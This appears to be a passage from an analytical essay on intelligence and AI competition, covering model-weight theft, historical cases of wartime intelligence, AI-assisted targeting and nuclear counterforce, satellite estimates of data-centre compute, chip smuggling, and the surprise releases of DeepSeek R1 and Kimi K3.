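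Countries can acquire tacit knowledge by doing the work themselves. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes how Chinese factories learned to make nose cones and fuselages for Western airliners, after which Chinese fighters began to have better-made fuselages. Learning this way can take a long time even for the original inventor. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines used to produce the most advanced chips, took 15 years to get from its first extreme-ultraviolet prototype to reliable production, according to Arena Magazine.

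The Soviet bomb partly supports Gilli and Gilli. The Americans took about three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to their first test. The Soviet Union took four years from Hiroshima to its first test, although it had an early start on the research, a detailed description of the bomb and the knowledge that it would work. It spent much of that time on industrial work that espionage could not replace.

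Britain is a harder case for Gilli and Gilli. Its scientists, including Fuchs, had helped build the bomb at Los Alamos. Yet Britain, which decided to make its own in January 1947, did not test one until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Tacit knowledge evidently mattered less here than how much each government was willing to spend and how many people it could order to do the work. They could answer that a 1940s bomb was simple by modern standards. *Military Technology* (2019), a shorter statement of the argument, accepts that Stalin's Soviet Union narrowed its military gap by copying but argues that weapons have since become far more complex.

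### Model weights

The weights of an AI model are a finished product, so a thief with suitable chips can immediately run as many exact copies as those chips allow, without the construction work that a stolen weapon blueprint would require. Stolen weights are therefore easy to copy even though AI models are among the most complex things that people make, which Gilli and Gilli's argument might suggest would make them hard to copy. Not all stolen software is this useful. The code from a stealth fighter, for example, works only with that aircraft's sensors, engines and controls.

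Someone who stole the weights would still lack most of the know-how behind them. The thief could not learn from them which training data the developer rejected, which experiments failed or how engineers kept thousands of chips working together for months. The thief could sell the model's services or adapt it to new tasks, but would have to learn how to train a better one. The theft would close much of the gap at once, but it would not raise *a*, the speed of the follower's own research in the formula above, so the gap would widen again as the leader advanced. Training code and research notes would help more with the next model, and hiring the leader's engineers might help most.

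This distinction weakens as models become better at AI research. The Soviets could copy the drawings from Los Alamos but not the skill of the physicists who made them. A stolen model that can write code and design experiments would give the thief some of the missing skill, and could speed up its research for as long as the model remained useful. But the leader would have the same model and perhaps a better one it had not yet released.

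## Intelligence and reconnaissance in war

Armies and navies spy on an enemy mainly to learn where its forces are and what they will do next. They use intercepted messages, aircraft, satellites and, increasingly, small drones. This knowledge does not always bring victory. In the Second World War, the defenders had decrypted the attackers' plans both on Crete in May 1941 and at Midway in June 1942, but they won only at Midway.

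### Midway and Crete

In 1942 the Americans held Midway, a small atoll in the Pacific. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the Japanese commander, planned to attack it and destroy the American carriers that came to its defence. He committed nearly every working ship in his navy but spread them out to hide their numbers, because he thought the Americans were demoralised and would refuse to fight a force that looked too strong. Cox (2017), in *Battle of Midway*, counts four Japanese carriers with 248 aircraft at the decisive point, against three American carriers with 233 aircraft and another 127 on the atoll. The rest of the Japanese fleet was too far away to help.

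According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History*, Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander, told Washington in late May that his codebreakers were intercepting about 60% of possible messages and decoding 40% of those, or roughly a quarter of the total. On 25 May they solved the cipher that the Japanese used for dates, and predicted attacks on the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, on 3 June and on Midway on 4 June. Two days later the Japanese changed their main cipher, and almost all new messages became unreadable. Nimitz's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, filled some of the gaps with his knowledge of Japanese habits and the weather. He forecast that the carriers would appear 175 nautical miles north-west of Midway at six in the morning on 4 June, and he was only slightly off. The American carriers were waiting north-east of the atoll. Their dive-bombers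 wrecked all four Japanese carriers, and the Americans lost one of their own.

The Americans were also lucky. Most of the aircraft from one carrier never found the enemy. Dive-bombers from another found it by following a lone Japanese destroyer, and happened to arrive at the same moment as a squadron from the third carrier. Cox thinks the battle could easily have gone the other way.

Good information did not help everyone who had it. Admiral Robert Theobald, who commanded in Alaska, also received the codebreakers' warnings but suspected a Japanese trick. He placed his main force 400 miles south of his base at Kodiak, and the Japanese landed on two of the Aleutians unopposed. Japanese analysts noticed that 72 of 180 messages from Pearl Harbor were marked urgent, and suspected that an American task force was at sea. Yamamoto never passed this on to his carriers, either because he assumed they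 already knew or because he would not break radio silence.

The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, quotes General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, as saying that without codebreaking the American fleet would have been "3,000 miles out of place" for the Battle of Midway. There would then have been no ambush, and the Japanese carriers would very probably have survived the day. Intelligence therefore decided the battle by the counterfactual test, although victory also took luck and brave pilots. It is much less likely to have decided the war, because American shipyards were about to outbuild Japan's many times over. Cox argues, however, that a defeat might have forced President Roosevelt to give up his policy of beating Germany first, with consequences nobody can trace.

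On Crete, about 42,000 Allied troops faced a German invasion from the air. The British decrypted an outline of the plan on 6 May 1941, and a week later the Allied commander, General Bernard Freyberg, received a long summary. Under the plan, German paratroops would seize three airfields, including Maleme in the west, and transport planes would then bring in more men. The attack came on 20 May, and the first day was a disaster for the Germans, who suffered more than 1,800 casualties. But that night the New Zealand troops on a hill overlooking Maleme withdrew, wrongly believing they were too weak to hold it. Transport planes were soon landing at about 20 an hour. By 1 June the Allies had evacuated most of their troops and lost the island.

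*Enigma decrypts and the Battle of Crete* (2016) repeats the usual explanation, that the defenders were too weak to use what they knew. The Germans controlled the air, and a New Zealand history in the digital archive NZETC describes severe shortages on the island. But the defenders had far more men and heavy weapons than the attackers, according to Richter in *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete*.

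*The Battle of Crete 1941*, a paper subtitled "The Poverty of Ultra", argues instead that the intelligence was worse than historians have claimed. Freyberg's summary mixed decrypted orders with British guesswork without distinguishing them. It forecast an invasion of 30,000 to 35,000 men, 10,000 of them by sea in about a dozen ships. In fact about 22,000 came by air, and the seaborne force was two battalions in small sailing vessels, which the Royal Navy scattered or destroyed. Once the fighting began, the codebreakers intercepted nothing about the German losses or the decision to stake everything on Maleme. On 21 May they learned that German planes could use the airfield there, but the message went out with a note that Freyberg had not been informed.

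The paper's criticism of Ultra is harsh, since the decrypts correctly identified the three airfields, which were the most useful thing to know. Still, its account changes the meaning of the case, because the defenders may have lost Crete partly through ignorance. Freyberg knew what the Germans intended to do a week before they did it, but on the decisive night neither he nor the battalion commanders at Maleme knew how close the Germans were to failure. Had they known, they might have held the hill or counter-attacked before dawn.

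### Where knowledge can replace force

Keegan covered both battles in *Intelligence in War*. Carr's *Only one factor among many* (2003) quotes his verdict that victory is "bought with blood rather than brains". Warner notes that David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, had already called intelligence a secondary factor in war.

*A fight between spies and might* (Los Angeles Times, 2004), a review of Keegan's book, replies that he overlooked surprise. War is difficult mainly because the enemy reacts, and a surprised enemy does not react until the surprise has passed. At Stalingrad in 1942, the Germans did not know that Stalin had gathered a large reserve, and the Soviets trapped some 200,000 men by attacking the weak flanks. The review accepts that armies still have to fight, but argues that the Germans might have routed the Soviet offensive if they had discovered the plan in time.

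The value of intelligence also depends on how evenly matched the two sides are. As the London Review of Books' *Ultra and Mediterranean Strategy 1941-1945* points out, the few decrypts that helped save Egypt in the summer of 1942 mattered more than the many the British had at El Alamein, when they were much the stronger side. In occupied Yugoslavia, the Allies had plenty of Ultra decrypts but no army there to use them.

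The contest formula from the race models gives the same pattern. Suppose good intelligence raises a side's chance of victory from 50% to 73%. The same improvement in performance would raise a 5% chance to about 12% and a 95% chance to about 98%. Intelligence would therefore decide 23 in every 100 evenly matched battles, but only seven or eight in every 100 nearly hopeless ones and three in every 100 nearly certain ones.

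The war in the Atlantic is harder to fit into Keegan's argument, because the side with better information often won by avoiding a fight. A convoy that knew where the U-boats were could sail around them. In the four months before July 1941, U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month. Once Bletchley was reading the naval Enigma with little delay, the average fell to 120,000 tons for the rest of the year, although Germany had more U-boats at sea. Hinsley cites a calculation that this saved about 350 ships. The direction of the effect is clear enough, but the estimate depends on an assumption about how many ships each extra U-boat would have sunk, and the New York Review of Books warns that the effects of most secret work are virtually impossible to quantify.

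Even this advantage had a limit, because knowing where enemy forces are can replace fighting them only while there is room to go around them. By March 1943 there were so many U-boats that convoys could no longer avoid them, and Allied losses rose close to a level that would have cut Britain's supply line. The Allies then defeated the U-boats in battle with stronger escorts, better radar and aircraft that could cover the middle of the ocean, and Ultra helped them find their targets.

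### The week without American intelligence

In March 2025 the United States cut off intelligence to Ukraine in the middle of a war, whereas historians can only imagine the Second World War without Ultra. Washington suspended both military aid and intelligence sharing after President Trump and President Zelensky argued in the Oval Office on 28 February. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) dates the intelligence pause from 3 March, while other accounts date it from 5 March. The pause ended on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire.

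The pause was close to a natural experiment, in which one factor changes for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. It came from a quarrel in Washington, not from events at the front.

Before it paused intelligence sharing, the United States had been supplying Ukraine with satellite images, radar data and alerts of Russian aircraft take-offs and missile launches, according to the Kyiv Independent's *What Trump's intelligence sharing pause cost Ukraine* (2025). Ukraine also lost access to images from the American company Maxar, whose satellites could photograph important places every three or four hours. It still had its own drones, radio intercepts, two satellites and some help from European allies. The pause may not have been complete. Kasapoğlu (2025), in *Ukraine Military Situation Report*, mentions unconfirmed reports that the United States kept sharing data for defence and withheld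 only what helped Ukraine to attack.

The most visible change came in Kursk, a Russian border region that Ukraine had partly occupied since August 2024. Meduza's *Especially problematic* (2025) reports that Russian troops retook eight settlements there on 8 and 9 March, compared with five in the whole of February. Ukraine had held at most 514 square miles, and Russia had regained slightly more than 70% of this by 12 March. The Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia's Kursk* (2025) reports that Russia retook about 110 square miles between the Oval Office argument and 11 March. By these figures, Russia had regained roughly 40 square miles a month for six months, then almost three times that monthly amount in under two weeks.

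People on the Ukrainian side described how losing American intelligence could have had this effect. A Ukrainian soldier who worked in intelligence told the Kyiv Independent that American images had let his side see a convoy coming and prepare for it, and that without them the troops were "somewhat 'blind'". HIMARS, the American rocket launcher that Ukraine used against supply lines and ammunition depots, relied heavily on American targeting data. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that maps the fighting every day, told the Washington Examiner that without such data artillery hits fewer targets and the enemy can gather unseen for an attack. The reports about civilians are weaker evidence. Russia attacked Odesa and other cities with missiles and drones during the pause, but it had done so before, and Kasapoğlu calls the claims of lost warning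 unverified.

Several other things could explain the Russian advance. Military aid stopped at about the same time. Ukraine had been losing ground in Kursk for months, and North Korean troops were helping Russia capture high ground there. Russia had assembled a large enough force to retake the region in late 2024 but had prioritized eastern Ukraine. The pause was also public, and Kremlin officials announced that they meant to exploit it, so the news alone may have led the Russians to attack harder. On other parts of the front, near Toretsk and Pokrovsk, the Ukrainians advanced during the same days.

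In its assessment of 9 March, which Diakonov (2025) quotes in *ISW*, ISW called the timing noteworthy but a direct link "unclear". Barros said that "correlation is not causation", though he was fairly confident that the cut-off had hastened Ukraine's decision to withdraw. He added that Russia might eventually have pushed the Ukrainians out anyway.

A week without weapons deliveries should have mattered less than a week without fresh targets, because Ukraine could go on firing shells that had already arrived. Okrainec also thinks that losing intelligence did more damage than losing weapons. The loss of American intelligence could still have mattered in Kursk even though Ukraine made gains at Toretsk and Pokrovsk. A source in Zelensky's administration told *Time* that the loss mainly affected operations inside Russia, where Ukraine presumably had fewer means of gathering intelligence itself.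 That would include Kursk but not Toretsk or Pokrovsk, which are in Ukraine.

Ukraine's forces had already been retreating for a long time, which makes it harder to blame the pause in intelligence sharing for their defeat in Kursk. Russia announced that it had retaken the whole region in late April, more than six weeks after the sharing resumed. The pause probably hastened a defeat that was already coming. A longer pause might have done far more damage. Calder Walton, a historian of intelligence, says in the Belfer Center's *U.S.-Ukraine Intelligence Sharing* (2025) that a lasting cut would be "catastrophic", but a one-week pause is too short to show whether he is right.

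### Sensors against cover and skill

After the Americans and their allies routed Iraq in 1991 with few losses of their own, some American officers expected that better sensors would soon decide most battles. Admiral William Owens, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that commanders would be able to watch almost everything of military importance on a battlefield 200 nautical miles square, day and night. Others wrote of "information dominance", a bolder version of information superiority.

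Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, drew the opposite lesson from the same war. In February 1991, an American cavalry regiment destroyed part of Iraq's Republican Guard, with very few losses, in a sandstorm that kept most aircraft away. The Iraqis had piled sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles stopped no shells and showed where the tanks were. Biddle argued that American technology was so deadly because the Iraqis made such mistakes, and that it would have achieved much less against a skilful army.

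In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle turned this into a general theory. He argued that by 1918 armies had learned to survive modern firepower by using cover, spreading out, moving in small groups, and suppressing the enemy with supporting fire. He called this the modern system. It is hard to learn, so new weapons and sensors mainly widen the gap between armies that have mastered it and armies that haven't. One of his later examples was Operation Anaconda, an American attack on al-Qaeda in an Afghan valley in March 2002. The Americans had watched the valley closely from the air, but by Biddle's account they found fewer than half of the enemy positions before their troops made contact.

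The war in Ukraine has tested this theory with far more sensors than Owens's generation had. By 2025, cheap drones monitored the ground for ten miles or more behind each side's front line and could often strike targets within minutes of detecting them. Soldiers adapted much as Biddle would expect. They moved in twos and threes, hid in cellars and woods, and waited for bad weather. Russian troops used fog as cover to enter Pokrovsk in November 2025. Both armies also attacked the drones. In March 2025, according to Kasapoğlu, the Ukrainians were using drones armed with shotguns to shoot down other drones, while Russian drones hunted the robotic vehicles that carried Ukrainian supplies.

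Biddle argued in 2023 that the war in Ukraine showed gradual change rather than a revolution. Drones have since made his argument harder to defend, at least as it applies to attackers. An army that wants to break through must eventually bring vehicles and troops together, and a column in the open now has little chance of going unseen. Cover and dispersion still keep defenders alive but are less useful to an army that needs to advance.

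None of this gave either side a lasting lead, because each could see the other. The result can be different when only one side has good drones. Azerbaijan used them effectively against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and won in six weeks, although it was also larger, richer and better armed. If sensing decides a battle at all, the gap between what each side can see probably matters more than the total amount both can see.

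AI could create such a difference by speeding up the work between spotting a target and firing at it. Software can search drone video and satellite images for vehicles, match them with intercepted signals, and give an officer a list of possible targets. Emelia Probasco, an American defence analyst, reported in 2024 that an American unit using a system called Maven needed about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Ukrainian and Russian engineers also put AI on drones so that they can stay locked on to a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar, of the think tank CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that this raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

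Producing target lists faster does not necessarily make them more accurate. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources said that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name, although they knew that about one in ten was wrong. The army denied that the system identified militants and called it a database for cross-checking intelligence. The Los Angeles Times review had argued 20 years earlier that precision is worthless if the attacker picks the wrong targets.

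In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the American political scientist James Fearon considers what much stronger AI would change. He thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific, where American bases are already vulnerable to missiles, at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he expects the defenders to respond with mobile launchers, submarines and dispersed bombers if they have time. He regards such advantages as important but not new in the history of military technology.

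### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Better reconnaissance could matter most against nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state deters attack because some of its weapons would survive a first strike and could destroy the attacker's cities. If a rival could locate all of the state's weapons, that protection would disappear.

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is undermining nuclear deterrence. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, explains that states protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them (in concrete silos, for example), hiding them, and having many of them. Improved accuracy has made hardening less effective. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo, and by 2017 it had about a 90% chance. Arms cuts since the Cold War have reduced the protection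 that comes from numbers.

Better sensors threaten the second method, which protects submarines and missiles on trucks. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send their findings to commanders much faster. It has also been able to track submarines, and at times during the Cold War it followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Lieber and Press accept that a state can still protect its arsenal, but they think doing so is getting harder, especially for weaker countries.

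Fast intelligence matters because the targets move. If the ground allows, a launcher that travels at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres half an hour after a satellite spots it. Cutting the delay to five minutes shrinks the area to search by a factor of 36, to about 35 square kilometres.

AI might reduce that delay, and it might also detect a submarine by combining many signals that are each too faint to reveal it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts worry advanced AI could find and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence.

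Critics have attacked the argument at several points. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines are vulnerable. Fearon's objection is broader. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and nobody could rehearse it. Suppose an attacker could find and destroy each of 100 mobile launchers with a probability of 95%. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, its chance of getting all of them would be about 0.6%. (In reality the attempts would be linked, because a breakthrough in tracking could expose every launcher and a software fault could save them all.)

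The defender can also make the task harder. It can build decoys, move its weapons at random, or keep submarines in a large lake, where enemy submarines cannot follow them. In an extreme case, it could hide bombs in the attacker's own country. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, who wrote a book on AI and nuclear war and argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer. The National Institute for Defense Studies' *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes another view, that even a vulnerable arsenal is a strong deterrent. A leader who is 95% sure of destroying every enemy weapon still has a one-in-20 chance of losing cities.

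Fearon's point about rehearsal is strong because it does not depend on how clever the AI is, but it applies more to striking submarines than to finding them. A navy can practise tracking submarines every day in peacetime and check its predictions against later sightings, so it could become justifiably confident that it knows their locations.

The timing of countermeasures is a bigger weakness in Fearon's argument. A country can update the software that analyses its sensor data in days, while a new class of submarine takes a decade or more to build. Decoys and air-gapped communications are quicker, but a government has to realise it needs them. If AI improved tracking very quickly, a state with a small arsenal might be exposed for months or years before it could respond. Fearon himself says the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation.

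### Why believing in exposure is dangerous

A crisis could become more dangerous even if nobody could find the weapons. Suppose a government expects to lose 90 units in a nuclear war if it strikes first and 100 if its rival does. It would strike only if it thought the chance of an attack was above 90%. Now suppose it comes to believe that its weapons are exposed, so waiting could also mean losing any means to retaliate or bargain. If this raises its expected loss from being struck first to 180, the threshold falls to 50%. The rival can work this out too, which gives it more reason to fear an attack and to strike first.

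Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes the argument that smaller nuclear states have an incentive to "go early and go massively" before they lose their weapons. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about AI, warning that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack. Fearon doubts that a leader would calmly plan a first strike and thinks mutual fear in a crisis is the more likely danger.

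A frightened government might send its launchers out of their bases, let junior officers fire without further orders, or prepare to launch as soon as its radars show an attack. It would take these steps to protect its weapons, but the steps would look much like preparations to use them. A rival with excellent sensors would detect the launchers' departure within minutes but would still have to guess the reason for it. In Endsley's terms, the rival would have better perception but still lack comprehension, which it would now need more urgently.

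Doubt can also restrain an attacker. Fearon points out that a military that fears hackers have got into its systems can't be sure that any complex operation will work, and that if both sides have this fear, it could be a mild force for peace. But if a government doubts instead that its own weapons would survive an attack, it becomes hasty rather than cautious.

AI may make such fears hard to settle. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A state that secretly learns to track its rival's submarines gains an advantage without frightening anyone, while one that only claims it can may cause a panic and gain nothing. If a state cannot track them, it has no convincing way to prove this to a rival that suspects it can.

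## What can be seen of a rival's AI programme today

Large data centres, like missile bases, are too big to hide and take a long time to build. The United States needed a secret satellite programme, Corona, to count Soviet missile sites. Today anyone can buy pictures of a rival's data centres, and Epoch AI publishes estimates of the computing power inside 99 data centres. Other parts of a rival's programme, such as rented chips and unreleased models, are much harder to observe.

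### From cooling fans to chips

AI data centres are easy to spot because they produce so much heat. A rack of recent Nvidia servers uses over 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. This equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

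Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate computing power from the cooling equipment. Analysts count the cooling units, measure the fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to work out how much heat the units can remove. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the cooling capacity also indicates the power supply. The calculation then has three steps:

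IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power needed to run each chip

Compute in H100-equivalents = number of chips × performance per chip ÷ performance of an H100

IT power is what the computers themselves can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. The power needed per chip includes its share of the surrounding equipment. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner is thought to have bought a few months earlier.

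The cooling step can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The flow of cooling water listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same capacity.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses this method on the site in Inner Mongolia where Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, began clearing land in October 2023. Four buildings have the dense cooling that AI needs, with a combined capacity of 286 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The capacities of the substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW) suggest this is about right. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district, which reduces the total to about 216 MW. One of the four buildings was not yet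 running in August 2026, which leaves 170 MW in use.

The three working buildings hold an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100, and all the chips together are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. Analysts concluded that the buildings were running partly because satellite images showed coloured fringes around the cooling fans. Satellites typically record each colour at a slightly different moment, so only a spinning fan leaves a fringe.

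Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts SpaceX's site in Tennessee at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW in August 2026. That is almost 14 times Horinger's compute, because Colossus 2 had 5.6 times the power and its Nvidia chips provided about 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt. With the same power, Horinger would still have only about 40% of Colossus 2's compute. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's compute from 7% to about 5.5% of Colossus 2's.

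Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Horinger, that range is about 120 to 240 MW. The guesses about chip types and occupied racks add more uncertainty. But even if Horinger had twice the estimated compute, it would have less than a sixth as much as Colossus 2 had in August.

Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once put the capacity of a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin at an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because its analysts confused air-cooled condensers with cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably small, so a country could hide its capacity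 by spreading it over many ordinary-looking buildings, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat.

Very large sites are harder to conceal and give more warning. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that sites take between one and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt after construction starts. Pictures taken during construction can also expose false claims. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows that the foundations weren't finished earlier that month, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August.

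Once a site is running, pictures show very little about who is using it or why. We know from company announcements that Colossus 2, which SpaceX's AI division owns, is also used by Anthropic, a competitor. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them to answer customers' queries, with no current plans to train models on them. That information came from people familiar with the project.

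### Smuggled and rented chips

The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so some Chinese buyers smuggle them in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many. Indictments and news investigations point to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that had gone missing or been diverted by the end of 2025. Nobody knows how much of the smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. It also separately estimates the total from the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. Combining the two estimates gives 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

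Smuggling sometimes leaves traces in trade statistics. Epoch AI reports that for 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad that they aren't allowed to buy, which is generally legal. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much compute they get this way, along with China's other sources of compute.

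| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

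The range of estimates for smuggling alone spans 16 times Horinger's entire estimated capacity. A single case can also shift the estimates a lot. When American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk raised its figure for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

Estimates of how much compute China rents are even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The top figure is roughly all the compute available for commercial rent worldwide, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the low end. The Institute for Progress expects the amount to grow from about one million in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

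Satellites can't help much when a rival rents servers abroad, because the data centre may be in Malaysia and have customers from several countries. Asia Times recounts a Wall Street Journal report that four Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 servers there. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Chinese companies probably prefer to rent outside the United States because they know Washington can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

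This uncertainty has little effect on judgments about who has more compute. Even 4.8 million H100-equivalents would be less than a quarter of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold by then. It matters more for judging whether export controls work. If Chinese labs have far more compute than Washington thinks, they are getting around the controls. If they have less, their engineers are getting more out of each chip, or distillation is helping them more than analysts suppose.

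### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 worked through problems step by step before answering, and DeepSeek reported that R1 beat o1 on several tests. A week later, Nvidia's share price fell sharply. President Trump said the release was a wake-up call, and DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in more than 120 countries.

Much of what surprised people about DeepSeek was already public. The company belonged to a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had spent roughly $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies had as many advanced chips, and all were big technology companies, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described his growing stock of chips to Chinese reporters in 2023. In November 2024 DeepSeek released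 a preview of its reasoning model. On 26 December it published V3, the model underlying R1, with a long technical report that put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million.

Some Americans had been paying attention to DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, had written about it several times, and some Pentagon employees were using its chatbot by autumn 2024. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote afterwards that V3 should have made people take notice a month earlier, and that his company had noticed. But senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading AI developers. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* infers that the intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research to warn anyone what DeepSeek had achieved. That is plausible, but outsiders could not distinguish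 it from a secret warning that officials ignored.

The Cipher Brief also lists some clues that seem convincing only in hindsight, such as the size of DeepSeek's office and the generous AI subsidies in its home city, Hangzhou. Many forgotten Chinese startups had offices and subsidies too. V3 is better evidence because it was a working model that anyone could test.

Officials had also heard from American companies that the lead was fragile. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in the Washington Post in July 2024 that the United States was ahead but far from guaranteed to stay there. In March 2025, after R1, OpenAI told the White House that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". In the same submission, it asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material. A company making such requests has a reason to say the American lead is shrinking even if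 it isn't, so officials needed some way to check.

In Endsley's terms, this was mainly a failure of comprehension. For example, many people compared the $5.6 million figure with the entire budgets of American labs and concluded that frontier AI had become almost free, although DeepSeek had said in its own report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out the cost of buying the chips. Amodei argued that V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost was roughly in line with the steady fall in training costs.

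Outsiders also didn't know which chips DeepSeek had used. The company said it had trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia was allowed to sell to China until late 2023. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, told a House committee that if DeepSeek had obtained banned chips, it would have had a reason to hide them.

An earlier warning might have changed American chip policy a little. Washington let Nvidia sell the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, until April 2025. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s, or 8% of ChinaTalk's total, though they are more useful for running finished models than this figure suggests. A warning in November 2024 could have prevented some of the last few months of sales, but smugglers might have made up part of the difference. Investors would have benefited more, since some sold Nvidia shares whose price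 rose above its earlier level within six months.

The surprise of DeepSeek's R1 release encouraged American companies to hurry. On the day of the crash, Altman promised to bring forward some of OpenAI's releases. Someone who had understood V3 in December would have had less reason to rush, but no warning could have kept DeepSeek from releasing R1 or put China in front.

### Kimi K3

Much of the American industry was surprised again when the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. Within a day K3 ranked first at building the visible parts of websites on a leaderboard run by Arena, a company that asks users to compare models. News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026) reported that David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, called the release "concerning" and blamed American regulation. Shen (2026), in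 *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

Observers had less excuse for confusion this time. ARY News' *China's Moonshot AI chases 'DeepSeek moment' with much-hyped model* (2026) reported on launch day that Moonshot's K3 ranked only ninth for text on Arena, and that the company itself said the model trailed the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier in the year, the US government had estimated the US lead at about eight months. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese AI Model Takes U.S. by Surprise* (2026) quotes Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, who called the response to K3 an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one in 2025.

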